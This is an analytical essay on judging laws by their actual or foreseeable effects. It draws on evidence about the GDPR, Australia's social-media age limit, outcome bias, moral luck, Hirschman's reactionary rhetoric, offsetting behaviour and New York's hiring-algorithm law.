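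Many Europeans seem to have used their new right to refuse. But the remaining cookies were about 8% more likely to reappear four weeks later, so the company could follow their owners for longer. The increase partly reflects who refused. Suppose nine of ten people keep their cookies, while the tenth deletes hers after each of three visits and so looks like three different people. The company sees twelve cookies, and if six of the nine people return within a month, half of the cookies reappear. If the tenth person refuses tracking instead, the company sees nine cookies and two-thirds of them reappear, although nobody else has changed their behavior. The number of cookies falls by 25%, but only 10% of the people have refused. Aridor and colleagues found signs of this pattern in their data, so 12.5% may overstate the share of people who refused.

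Websites also use outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors usually receive some of the visitor's data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) counted the vendors on more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May 23 and early December 2018, using software that simulated a visitor in France. Within a week of the deadline, the average website had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, or by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, above all Google and Facebook, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. By the end of the year, both changes had disappeared except among advertising vendors. Websites still used 6% fewer of these than before, and concentration among them was still 6.3% higher.

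This study has no control group, because websites outside the EU must also obey the GDPR if they target Europeans, and some firms may extend the new rules to all their visitors to save trouble. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared vendor use before and after the deadline. That comparison is fairly safe over one week, because most of the drop came within days of the deadline and it's hard to think of another cause. It is riskier over six months, because websites had been adding vendors for years, so vendor use could have returned to its old level even if the law had a lasting effect. But that growth was probably too slow to hide much of an effect. Vendor use had grown by 6% in the year before the deadline. At that rate, the average website would have had about 14.9 vendors by December without the law, which matches the final scan.

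The largest estimate of harm concerns phone apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. They estimate that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by 47.2%. Using a model of the app market, they also estimate a long-run loss of 32% in *consumer surplus*, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay for them.

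Most of the apps that closed had few users, so the new apps that never appeared probably matter more. Developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages half of them from trying will prevent many successes along with the failures. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, NBER's summary of the study.

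The comparison behind these figures is weaker than the one in the travel study. Janßen and colleagues had difficulty identifying apps that the law didn't affect, so anything else that happened to app developers in 2018 could look like an effect of the GDPR. They also checked Apple's store, where the number of new apps halved too, which makes it less likely that a policy change at Google was responsible. But the GDPR also applied to Apple's store, so it can't serve as a control group, and the Apple figures cover new apps but not closures. Their survey of 650 German developers is better evidence that the law had some effect. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

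The United States provides a rough control group for measuring the GDPR's effect on investment in young companies. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) describes how Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019. The monthly number of deals fell by 26.1% in the EU relative to the US, and the effect was larger in the first six months after the law's 2018 deadline than in the next six. This comparison would overstate Europe's loss if the law moved investment from the EU to the US. If 10 deals moved, the gap would widen by 20, twice what Europe had lost. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so such moves probably don't explain most of the gap. Some investors also acted before the deadline. Deals with consumer-facing companies had already fallen after the law's adoption in 2016, although the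 published paper, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, describes the effects between adoption and the deadline as considerably smaller.

Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, use a more demanding design, a *triple difference*. They compare industries that rely heavily on data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States, and then compare the two gaps. Anything that hits all European companies equally drops out of the calculation, whether it is a slump or harm done by the GDPR. Financing rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by a relative 19.2% in the European industries that rely heavily on data. Some of these investors may have stayed and taken on a European partner. In an earlier version of the paper, Jia, Jin and colleagues found that American investment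 in the EU had fallen overall, but that joint deals, especially ones led by Europeans, made up for part of the decline.

The evidence is strongest for the law's early effects on cookies and vendors. The law probably also reduced investment and the number of new apps, but I would not rely on the exact percentages, especially the modelled loss of 32%.

### Whether the GDPR was worth it

The privacy gains in these studies are modest. Some people refused tracking, websites cut their advertising vendors slightly, and apps became less intrusive, although Janßen and colleagues note that the change in apps partly continued an earlier trend. None of the studies measured whether fewer people suffered identity theft, manipulation or embarrassment, and a count of vendors is a poor substitute for measuring those harms. Going from 14.5 vendors to 12.4 removes about 15% of the risk if every vendor adds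 the same amount, but almost none if one large vendor can already assemble a detailed profile, because websites tended to drop the small vendors and keep Google.

Even if we could measure privacy perfectly, we would still have to put a value on it to compare it with the law's costs. The estimate for apps leaves that value out, as its authors acknowledge. If apps are worth $100 a year to someone beyond what she pays for them, a 32% loss costs her $32, and the law benefits her only if she values the extra privacy at more than that. Surveys suggest that people value privacy highly, but in experiments they often give up personal information for a small reward. The experiments may understate privacy's value, since few people know what a company will do with their data. Someone who regards privacy as a right may reject this comparison, but would still have to decide how many useful apps to give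 up for it.

The answer also depends on when the effects are measured. An evaluator who stopped after a week would have found fewer vendors and a more concentrated market, while one who waited until December would have found hardly any change in either. Long-run effects matter more to the public, but short-run effects are easier to measure because other events have had less time to interfere. The travel study ends in July 2018, so it can't show whether Europeans kept refusing cookies or got tired of the pop-ups.

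Averages also hide who gained and who lost. People who refused tracking got what they wanted. Those who accepted it may have become easier to predict, which helps them if companies use the data to show them better offers but hurts them if companies charge them more. Small vendors lost customers, while the use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled. Google and Facebook temporarily increased their share of the vendor market. Someone concerned mostly with the power of large technology firms could therefore judge the law more harshly than someone concerned mostly with being able to refuse tracking, even if they agree on all the figures.

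Weak enforcement also makes the law's effects harder to judge. European regulators issued few fines in 2018, and the first ones for illegal cookies came in December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In a survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 21 of 30 national data protection authorities reported that they lacked the staff, money and technology they needed. All of these estimates therefore measure the effects of the law as regulators enforced it. For example, the 12.5% drop in cookies is an average across travel websites, including some that ignored the law. If half of them ignored it, the drop on the rest would have been about 25%. Stricter enforcement might have protected privacy more and also closed more apps.

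An account of what the GDPR did in 2018 has to include its weak enforcement. Whether weak enforcement is a reason to repeal the law depends on how easily governments could fix it. They could address a shortage of staff through their national budgets. But the law itself left enforcement to national authorities with unequal resources, and gave the lead in cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a firm has its main European base. It is fair to hold these design choices against the law.

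In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, partly to reduce the number of consent requests. The studies above are only an indirect guide to whether legislators should adopt the proposal, because they estimate the effect of having the GDPR at all, whereas legislators now have to compare it with an amended version. Most of the cost to app developers might remain even if every consent request disappeared.

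### Australia's minimum age for social media

Researchers have begun to measure both the output and the outcome of Australia's age limit for social media. Since December 10, 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but the law doesn't punish children or their parents, and children can still watch public videos without an account. The government's stated aim was to reduce or delay children's exposure to harm online and support their healthy development. Closed accounts are therefore the output, a change in how much children use social media is the intermediate step, and safer, healthier children are the outcome.

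The law's output was moderate. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by Australia's online safety regulator, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% to 42.1%. A January survey of 898 parents, reported by Shepparton News, produced a similar result, with about seven in ten children who had been on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok still having an account.

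Use changed less than account ownership. In the second survey, 81.5% of the children had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). That is nearly twice the share with an account, so about half of the users had no account of their own. FBC News' *Most Australian teens still on social media* (2026) reports that most children were using social media as often as before.

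Few of the children who kept their accounts needed much ingenuity to do so. When eSafety asked them why they still had an account, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. About 37% had listed their age as 16 or over. A separate survey of teenagers, in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), found that between 15% and 19% had used a fake account. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) adds that between 9% and 29% had used someone else's account.

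Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65.4% thought the law had not affected them at all. The law may also have had side effects. Children used messaging apps and online games more often, and the share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, perhaps because some children had started to hide it.

These are before-and-after figures, and no group of Australian children was exempt from the law and could serve as a control. Barnes and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a *regression discontinuity* design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. A teenager a month under 16 should be much like one a month over 16, except that the law covers only the younger one. If the law works, social media use should jump at the sixteenth birthday. They followed 408 teenagers and found no clear jump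 in daily use or in hours spent.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The study was planned so that it would probably detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, and it could easily have missed a gap of 10 points. It also focuses on teenagers close to 16, for whom the law is hardest to enforce, because software that guesses ages from a selfie is most likely to mistake someone for a 16-year-old when they are almost 16.

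A rough difference-in-differences estimate from their figures gives a very different answer. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the law cut their daily use by 18 percentage points. But daily use was stable among 12- and 13-year-olds, whom the law also covers, and the groups are small. If the over-16s made up a fifth of the sample, the nine-point rise represents about seven people. The law probably had a small effect on use by the spring, but the size of that effect is not yet known.

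The law had mostly not kept children off social media, so the wellbeing figures do not show that keeping them off has no benefit. The figures are evidence against the law as platforms had applied it by April, and the regulator announced in March that it was moving towards enforcement. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it too early to call the policy a failure, and said mental health, sleep and self-harm were among the things that matter more than social media use.

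According to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026), the government compares the age limit on social media to a minimum drinking age. On that view, the law should be judged by whether children who are now eight or nine grow up expecting to wait. There is a hint of such a change in the share of children who agreed that most kids their age use social media, which fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. Both research teams planned to survey their participants again at the end of 2026, a year after the law took effect.

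### Why outputs impress people

A government that wants credit for a law can usually announce its outputs long before anyone has measured its outcomes, and the public may prefer to hear about the outputs. Van Ryzin, Grosso and Charbonneau tested for this preference among 840 American adults in *Evidence of an Output Bias in the Judgment of Public Performance*. Everyone read about a real programme that helps students with disabilities finish high school, at a cost of $350,200. Some learned that it had served 206 students, at $1,700 each. Others learned that it had helped 34 students to graduate who would not have done so otherwise, at $10,300 each. The first group rated the programme more highly, although being served is no benefit in itself and the second group had been told what the programme achieved. A similar test with an HIV prevention programme (104 people served, or 11 infections prevented)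 found a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be chance.

People may mistake outputs for outcomes. Someone who hears that a clinic gave 1,000 flu vaccinations may assume it prevented 1,000 cases. The true number is nearer 50, because most of those people would not have caught flu and the vaccine works only about half the time. People may also be put off by the higher cost per outcome. A cost per graduate will always look worse than a cost per student, because it divides the same budget by a smaller number.

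A second experiment, with 1,105 adults, supports the explanation about price. This time Van Ryzin and colleagues left out the cost per person and stressed that a rigorous evaluation had shown that the programme caused the 34 graduations. People now rated the programme more highly when told about the outcome. Since the wording and the price information changed together, we can't tell which mattered. The published questionnaire also gives the total cost as $305,200 in the versions that mention only the outcome and $350,200 in the others. This is probably a misprint, but if respondents saw those figures, the programme had the further advantage of looking cheaper in the outcome-only versions.

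The people who heard both numbers gave the lowest ratings. They may have read 34 out of 206 as a success rate of 17%, even though many of the other students would have graduated without help. An official who reports both numbers therefore also needs to explain how many students would have graduated anyway.

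## Actual effects against foreseeable effects

The case for judging a law by its effects is that legislators make laws to change people's lives. Their good intentions help nobody until someone acts on them, so a law can change lives only through its effects.

It is almost true by definition that a law changes lives only through its effects, since an effect is the difference the law makes. The claim that legislators make laws to change lives is easier to dispute. Anderson and Pildes would answer that laws also express attitudes, as when a city insults people by closing their park. But the argument works for most regulation. A rule about scam advertisements, for example, costs platforms money and hits some honest traders along with the fraudsters, and it is hard to see what could justify those burdens except some benefit to the public.

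Its conclusion is ambiguous because "effects" could mean a law's actual effects or its foreseeable ones. Friedman presumably meant actual effects when he spoke of results. But even someone who cares only about results has to judge new bills by their foreseeable effects. The two standards usually lead to the same judgment, because likely effects usually occur, but they differ when a reasonable law turns out badly or a reckless one turns out well.

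### Jackson's doctor

Philosophers have had the same dispute about individual actions. Consequentialists believe that an action's consequences alone make it right or wrong, but some mean its actual consequences and others mean its expected consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. On the actual-consequence view, Alice was wrong to buy the ticket, although some defenders of the view add that she doesn't deserve blame. On the expected-consequence view, she did the right thing.

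The philosopher Frank Jackson published the best-known case for expected consequences in 1991. *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (Mason, 2013) quotes it in full. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Jackson thinks it obvious that she should prescribe drug A.

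To see why, suppose a full cure is worth 100, relief 80 and death −10,000. Drug A is then worth about 80, while drugs B and C each have an expected value of (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −10,000) = −4,950.

Now suppose that B happens to be the cure. The actual-consequence view implies that Jill ought to prescribe B. More oddly, it also implies that she knows in advance that prescribing A is wrong, since she knows that either B or C would do better. *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, explains why this is awkward. If Jill had to choose between no treatment and one drug that might be a cure or a poison, defenders of the view could say that she doesn't know what she ought to do, so she plays it safe. With three drugs, they have to say that a conscientious doctor does something she knows is wrong.

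They can reply that conscientious people sometimes accept a small wrong to avoid the risk of a much worse one. Fred Feldman, who discusses a similar case, insists that the right treatment is the one that would in fact be best. He also denies that using expected consequences makes the theory more practical. To apply this standard strictly, Jill would have to list every treatment and every possible result, and give each result a probability and a value.

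Part of the disagreement is about words. Mason favors judging acts by their expected consequences but notes that people use "ought" for different purposes. If Jill later discovers that blood type determines which drug works, she can say that B would have been right, because she wants to do better with her next patient. John can say that she was right to prescribe A, because he wants doctors who don't gamble with his life.

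Legislators can find themselves in Jill's position. Suppose they can pass either a modest rule that will stop about half of all scam advertisements or one of two ambitious rules. One ambitious rule would end nearly all online fraud and the other would bring down the payment system, but engineers can't tell which is which. The modest rule is the right one to pass. If engineers later work out which ambitious rule is safe, legislators should amend the law, but they have no reason to regret their original vote.

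The actual-consequence view also depends on a fact about what would have happened if people had acted differently. Where the result depends on chance, there may be no such fact, just as there may be none about how an untossed coin would have landed. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, calls the view's foundations "highly dubious" and considers using probabilities to repair them, which would bring the view closer to the foreseeable-consequence view. The problem is less serious for a law that affects millions of people separately than for a rule against a single disaster, because most of the chance variation averages out over many separate cases.

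Anyone who judges an act by its expected rather than actual consequences has to decide whose evidence counts. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Bob doesn't notice that some meat is rotten and feeds it to his children, who get sick. He could easily have foreseen this if he had been paying attention. If his son Don feeds the same meat to his little sister without knowing that rotten meat makes people ill, only better-informed people could have foreseen the result. Legislators who vote for a bill without reading the evidence are like Bob, and can rarely claim to be like Don because they can ask experts.

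On Zimmerman's narrower test, people's obligations depend on the justified beliefs they already hold. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic objects that this makes it hard to explain why conscientious people look for more evidence. On Zimmerman's view, a legislator who commissions a study changes what she ought to do, whereas most of us would say she is trying to find out what she ought to do. Asking what a careful person could have predicted avoids this problem, because careful people look for evidence.

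### A rule against a rare disaster

The choice of standard matters most for rules that prevent rare disasters. Imagine a rule that costs $100 million a year and removes a 2% yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $10 billion. Each year it averts an expected loss of $200 million (2% of $10 billion), which is twice its cost, so it is well worth passing.

However, there is an 82% chance (0.98 to the tenth power) that no disaster would have struck in those ten years even without the rule. If so, the rule's actual effect was to cost the public $1,000 million for nothing. In the other 18% of cases, it prevented at least one disaster and saved at least $9,000 million after its costs. Either way, the public sees ten years of bills and no disaster. People who looked only at that record would always call the rule a waste. They would usually be right about its actual effect but wrong to think that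 legislators should not have passed it.

An opponent of the rule could fairly question the estimate that the yearly risk of disaster is 2%, since the rule costs more than it saves if the risk is below 1%. A decade without a disaster in a country without the rule is only weak evidence about the risk. Suppose people start out thinking that 2% and 0.5% are equally likely. Such a decade has an 82% chance of happening if the yearly risk is 2% and a 95% chance if it is 0.5%, so afterwards people should still give the 2% figure a probability of 46%. In a country with the rule, a decade without a disaster is no evidence at all, because the rule would have prevented the disaster whatever the risk was.

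Data from many countries provide better evidence. If 50 similar countries went without the rule for ten years, they would suffer about ten disasters in total. Analysts can also count near misses or test how often each safeguard fails. Comparing countries doesn't work for a disaster that would strike all of them at once, as a severe pandemic or an AI catastrophe might.

Multiplying the loss by its probability is one reasonable way to weigh a risk, but Mason suggests that it may sometimes be better to choose the option with the least bad worst case, for example when the risk falls mostly on one group. If the disaster would ruin a single region, a country might sensibly pay more than $200 million a year to prevent it.

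Legislators may be tempted to repeal the rule because doing so saves $100 million a year and they would still have a 92% chance of finishing a four-year term without a disaster.

### Luck and blame

Suppose two countries repeal the rule on the same evidence, and only one of them has the disaster. Its ministers may have to resign, while those in the other country get credit for cutting costs. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this *moral luck* in a pair of articles in the 1970s.

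The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) sets out a puzzle about blame. Most people accept that we should judge others only for what they can control. In one example, two drivers forget to get their brakes checked and both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in his path. Many people would still blame that driver more, although neither man controlled where the child was. Criminal law often works the same way. American courts punish murder more heavily than attempted murder, even if the intended victim survived only because he tripped as the bullet arrived.

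Zimmerman argues that the unlucky driver is to blame for more things but is no more blameworthy than the lucky one. Nagel doubted that anyone could keep luck out of judgments of blame so easily. Luck also affects which situations people face. A German who collaborated with the Nazis might have led a good life if his company had moved him to Argentina in 1929. Luck affects people's characters too, and if we subtract everything that depends on it, there may be nothing left to blame.

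Jackson's standard has a version of this problem. He held that "we must perforce use what is available to us at the time", which protects Jill from blame for an unlucky result. But he also required people to have the right desires. Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, objects that outside influences shape desires too, so whether someone meets Jackson's standard still depends partly on luck.

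Whether the repeal was a bad bet depends on the cost of the rule and on the size and probability of the loss, which were the same in both countries. The puzzle of moral luck affects how much blame the ministers deserve, but we don't need to solve it to judge the repeal.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result, even when they try. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one story, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. His doctor decides to go ahead. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions. The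 researchers afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, although the ratings from those seven had shown the same bias.

In another experiment, the bias led students to favour a partner who had made the worse decision. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a course on decision making to imagine a partner who picks decks of cards for both of them. A red card wins each of them $20. In one version, the partner draws first from a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards, then from an ordinary deck that is half red. A red card from the mystery deck is weak evidence that the deck has many red cards, so a partner who wins with it should stay with that deck and one who loses should switch. The partner always switched, which was the better choice only after a loss. Yet among students whose partner won both times, 13 became more willing to let the partner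 choose for them and 1 became less willing. Among those whose partner lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

These were small experiments, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery test with 692 people and found a larger bias. Each person read only one version of the story, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it. Success raised the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations.

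In 2022, psychologists extended the test to pandemic policy, with roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. When a policy aimed to help either health or the economy without hurting the other, people rated it only by its outcome. When a policy helped one at the expense of the other, such as by closing businesses, politics also mattered. Republicans then favoured Republican decision-makers as well as successful ones. Democrats showed a stronger outcome bias and favoured decisions that put health first.

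Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey told their students everything the doctor knew, but voters seldom know everything a regulator knew. Suppose half of all regulators are careful and run a 1% risk of disaster, and the other half are careless and run a 5% risk. After a disaster, a voter who can't tell them apart should raise her estimate that her regulator was careless from 50% to 83%. If the files then prove that the regulator was careful, the disaster is no longer evidence of carelessness. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are especially useful evidence when decision-makers have a motive to deceive people about what they knew.

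### When "nobody could have known" is an excuse

Ministers often have such a motive. If a law fails, they can say that nobody could have known, and they control much of the evidence on that point because they decide which studies to commission and can avoid a question if they expect an awkward answer. Voters can at least see whether losses to scams have risen or fallen. Judging ministers only by actual effects, and accepting no excuses, would also give them a strong reason to find out in advance whether a law will work.

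However, judging ministers by actual effects would discourage them from taking good bets. Suppose that a law has a 60% chance of saving the public $500 million and a 40% chance of wasting $100 million. Its expected gain is $260 million, but a minister who would lose her job over a failure may leave it alone. She would also be safer repealing a rule against rare disasters. Ministers can make excuses under this standard too, because if scam losses rise after a law passes, they can always say that losses would have risen even more without it.

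The standard of foreseeable effects is stricter than its critics assume, because it includes what ministers could have found out. Voters may even apply it too strictly. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it seemed to others beforehand, so after a disaster many voters will think it was easy to foresee. Ministers could protect themselves and the public by publishing their forecasts, with probabilities, before the vote.

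This excuse no longer holds once legislators learn of a law's bad results, because keeping the law is a new decision, made with better evidence. When they passed the scam-advertisement law, they may have seen only a one-in-five chance that false reports would ruin honest traders. If two years of complaints show that this is happening, anyone who votes to keep the law unchanged foresees the harm. Legislators who never ask for the figures are like Bob with the rotten meat.

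For most laws, the two standards converge over time, because a law's past effects become the best evidence about its future ones. Rules against rare disasters are the exception, because their record contains so little information that legislators must keep relying on estimates.

### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

Before a law has a track record, people can only argue about its predicted effects. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Hirschman (1988) identified three predictions that opponents of reform have tended to make. *Perversity* is the claim that a reform will achieve the opposite of its aim. The scam-advertisement law, for instance, might increase fraud because people start to trust the advertisements that remain. *Futility* is the claim that a reform will change nothing, perhaps because scammers post their advertisements again. *Jeopardy* is the claim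 that it will endanger something earlier reformers achieved, such as free speech. Hirschman thought that opponents argue this way because the aims of reform are usually popular, which makes its effects easier to attack.

The perversity argument was already in use in 1833, when the English writer Edward Bulwer-Lytton called the Poor Laws, which Parliament had passed to relieve distress, "the arch-creator of distress". A year later Parliament acted on this kind of reasoning and confined poor relief to workhouses harsh enough to deter applicants. According to Hirschman, the results were so ugly that they discredited the argument for a long time. It returned in the United States, where Charles Murray wrote in 1984 that Americans had "tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead".

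Hirschman accepted that laws sometimes backfire, but thought this happens far less often than critics claim. He argued that a side effect usually cancels only part of a law's benefit, as job losses probably do with the minimum wage. Seat belts may make some drivers more careless, but if belts reduced the risk of dying in a crash by 40%, deaths would rise only if people had at least 67% more crashes. Some programmes barely affect behaviour at all, since nobody is likely to blind himself to claim a disability benefit. Legislators also tend to revise their policies, which gives them a chance to notice and correct a harmful tendency.

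Hirschman investigated one perversity claim himself. Colombia passed a land law in 1936 to turn tenants into owners. According to most local accounts, landowners responded by evicting their tenants, who became landless labourers. After studying the historical record, Hirschman became certain that these accounts were unfair and that the law had done some good. But one case can't show how often such claims are wrong, and neither Hirschman nor Friedman offered a count.

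Hostile reviewers of Hirschman's later book on the subject complained that he had avoided the real question. According to Mises Review, he classified free-market arguments instead of answering them. Chronicles claimed that the right's predictions about liberal ideas had usually come true. The reviewers have a point, because an argument can be old and predictable and still be correct. Edmund Burke warned in 1790 that the French Revolution would end in an "ignoble oligarchy", and Hirschman himself called Burke's foresight uncanny.

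A better response is to test these claims, since each is about a law's actual effects. A perversity claim is true if the law moved its intended outcome in the wrong direction, and a futility claim is true if the law hardly moved that outcome at all. A critic can't consistently make both claims about the same outcome. Early evidence on Australia's age limit for social media fits the futility claim fairly well, although the limit probably had a small effect. Jeopardy claims are the hardest to settle because, even with perfect measurements, people would still disagree about how much fraud prevention would justify losing some free speech.

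Before a law passes, legislators can ask its critics how likely the harm they predict is. If a critic gives the takedown rule a 30% chance of increasing fraud losses within two years, legislators can weigh that forecast and later check it. They learn little from a claim that the rule will backfire. They should also ask for probabilities from the law's supporters, who often argue that only reform can prevent a disaster, a claim Hirschman called "imminent danger". If the disaster is rare, this claim is hard to refute, because both supporters and opponents would expect a decade without one after the law passes.

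## How incentives separate a rule's effects from its aims

A critic who gives the takedown rule a 30% chance of increasing fraud should be able to explain how that would happen. Usually the explanation is that a rule changes incentives, and people and firms respond in ways that suit them but may help the rule's aim only a little, or even hurt it. Researchers have identified several such responses, and most leave traces that an evaluator can look for.

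### Offsetting behaviour

In 1975, the year of Friedman's interview, the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of car safety. American regulators had begun in the 1960s to require seat belts, padded dashboards and other protective equipment. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without it. Peltzman pointed out that a driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to slow down. He compared actual deaths with a projection of deaths without the rules, and concluded that riskier driving had offset virtually all of the equipment's effect. Some of his data suggested that the equipment had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

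Pedestrian deaths are the right test of whether seat belts make drivers careless. A belt protects only the person wearing it, so more careless driving should kill more people outside the car. Offsetting behaviour generally shows up as a harm that grows just outside what the rule covers. Australian children's increased use of messaging apps and games after the age limit for social media may have been a mild case.

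Later studies found that drivers offset much less of the benefit of safer cars than Peltzman had estimated. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as they began requiring seat belt use, and reported in 2003 that belt use reduced total deaths. They found no significant evidence of more careless driving, although belts saved fewer lives than the government had estimated. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit studied NASCAR races and found that drivers took more risks as their cars became safer, but that total injuries still fell. Peltzman's result also depended on his projection, and a moderate error in it could create or hide an effect of 20%. Drivers probably offset some of the benefit of safer cars, but far from all of it.

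### Obeying a rule without serving its aim

Peltzman's drivers were not trying to get around anything. Firms sometimes are, and they can often do so without breaking the law.

A regulator usually can't observe what it cares about, so it sets a target for something it can count. Firms then have a reason to improve the count in the easiest way. For example, the English health service told emergency departments to deal with nearly all patients within four hours. Hospitals began to admit or discharge an unusually large number of patients in the last few minutes before the deadline, and when results cluster just inside a limit like this, somebody is probably acting to meet the limit itself.

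The economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye later estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%, even though it distorted some medical decisions. The distortion alone therefore doesn't show that the target failed. A better sign of failure is that the measure improves while independent evidence about the aim does not. If platforms take down twice as many scam advertisements but banks refund as many victims as before, the takedowns are not doing much to prevent scams.

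Targets work worst when they are only loosely connected to the aim. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, see this problem in rules for AI models with many uses. The same model might write children's stories and screen job applicants, which raise different concerns. Its uses tend to share only technical properties, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Regulators like these properties because they are easy to define and measure, but they are often poor proxies for harm. A developer could get under a size limit without making the stories more suitable for children or the screening fairer.

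*Symbolic compliance* means setting up policies, committees or audits that look like obedience but change little. Firms are most tempted to do this when a law is vague and outsiders can see their procedures but not the results. One sign of it is a procedure that could never reveal a problem. If an ethics committee has not delayed any product in five years, the people developing the products may be very careful, or the committee may have no power.

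In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work at technology firms. They found that the work had become more professional and routine, but that the people doing it often lacked training and support from their employers. They want regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance. Their findings are consistent with symbolic compliance but don't prove it, because a sincere firm with too few trained staff would look much the same. About two-thirds of the studies relied at least partly on interviews, which are better evidence of what employees think than of how a product affects its users.

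A firm can also redesign a product to comply with a rule's text while defeating its aim, as the platform did when it hid its report button. American fuel-economy rules were for years less strict for light trucks than for cars, and Chrysler designed the PT Cruiser, which most people would call a car, to qualify as a truck. Comparing changes in a product with the wording of the legal definition can help reveal this kind of redesign. If the changes closely match the wording and people go on using the product as before, the firm probably made them with the definition in mind.

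### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 has given employers opportunities to respond in most of these ways. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law's aim as combating discrimination in hiring. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, summarises the requirements in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

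The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law relies on publicity and the threat of liability under other laws to make employers choose fairer software.

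In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked what a random sample of 391 employers had posted. The sample came from a list made up mostly of firms that hire Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the employers' websites and their profiles on two job sites as if applying for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates, including 11 that had posted both. The rates were hardly better among the 267 employers with openings in New York, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

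The study can't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have sent their notices by email. More importantly, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, such as a human's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. Nobody outside a firm can tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

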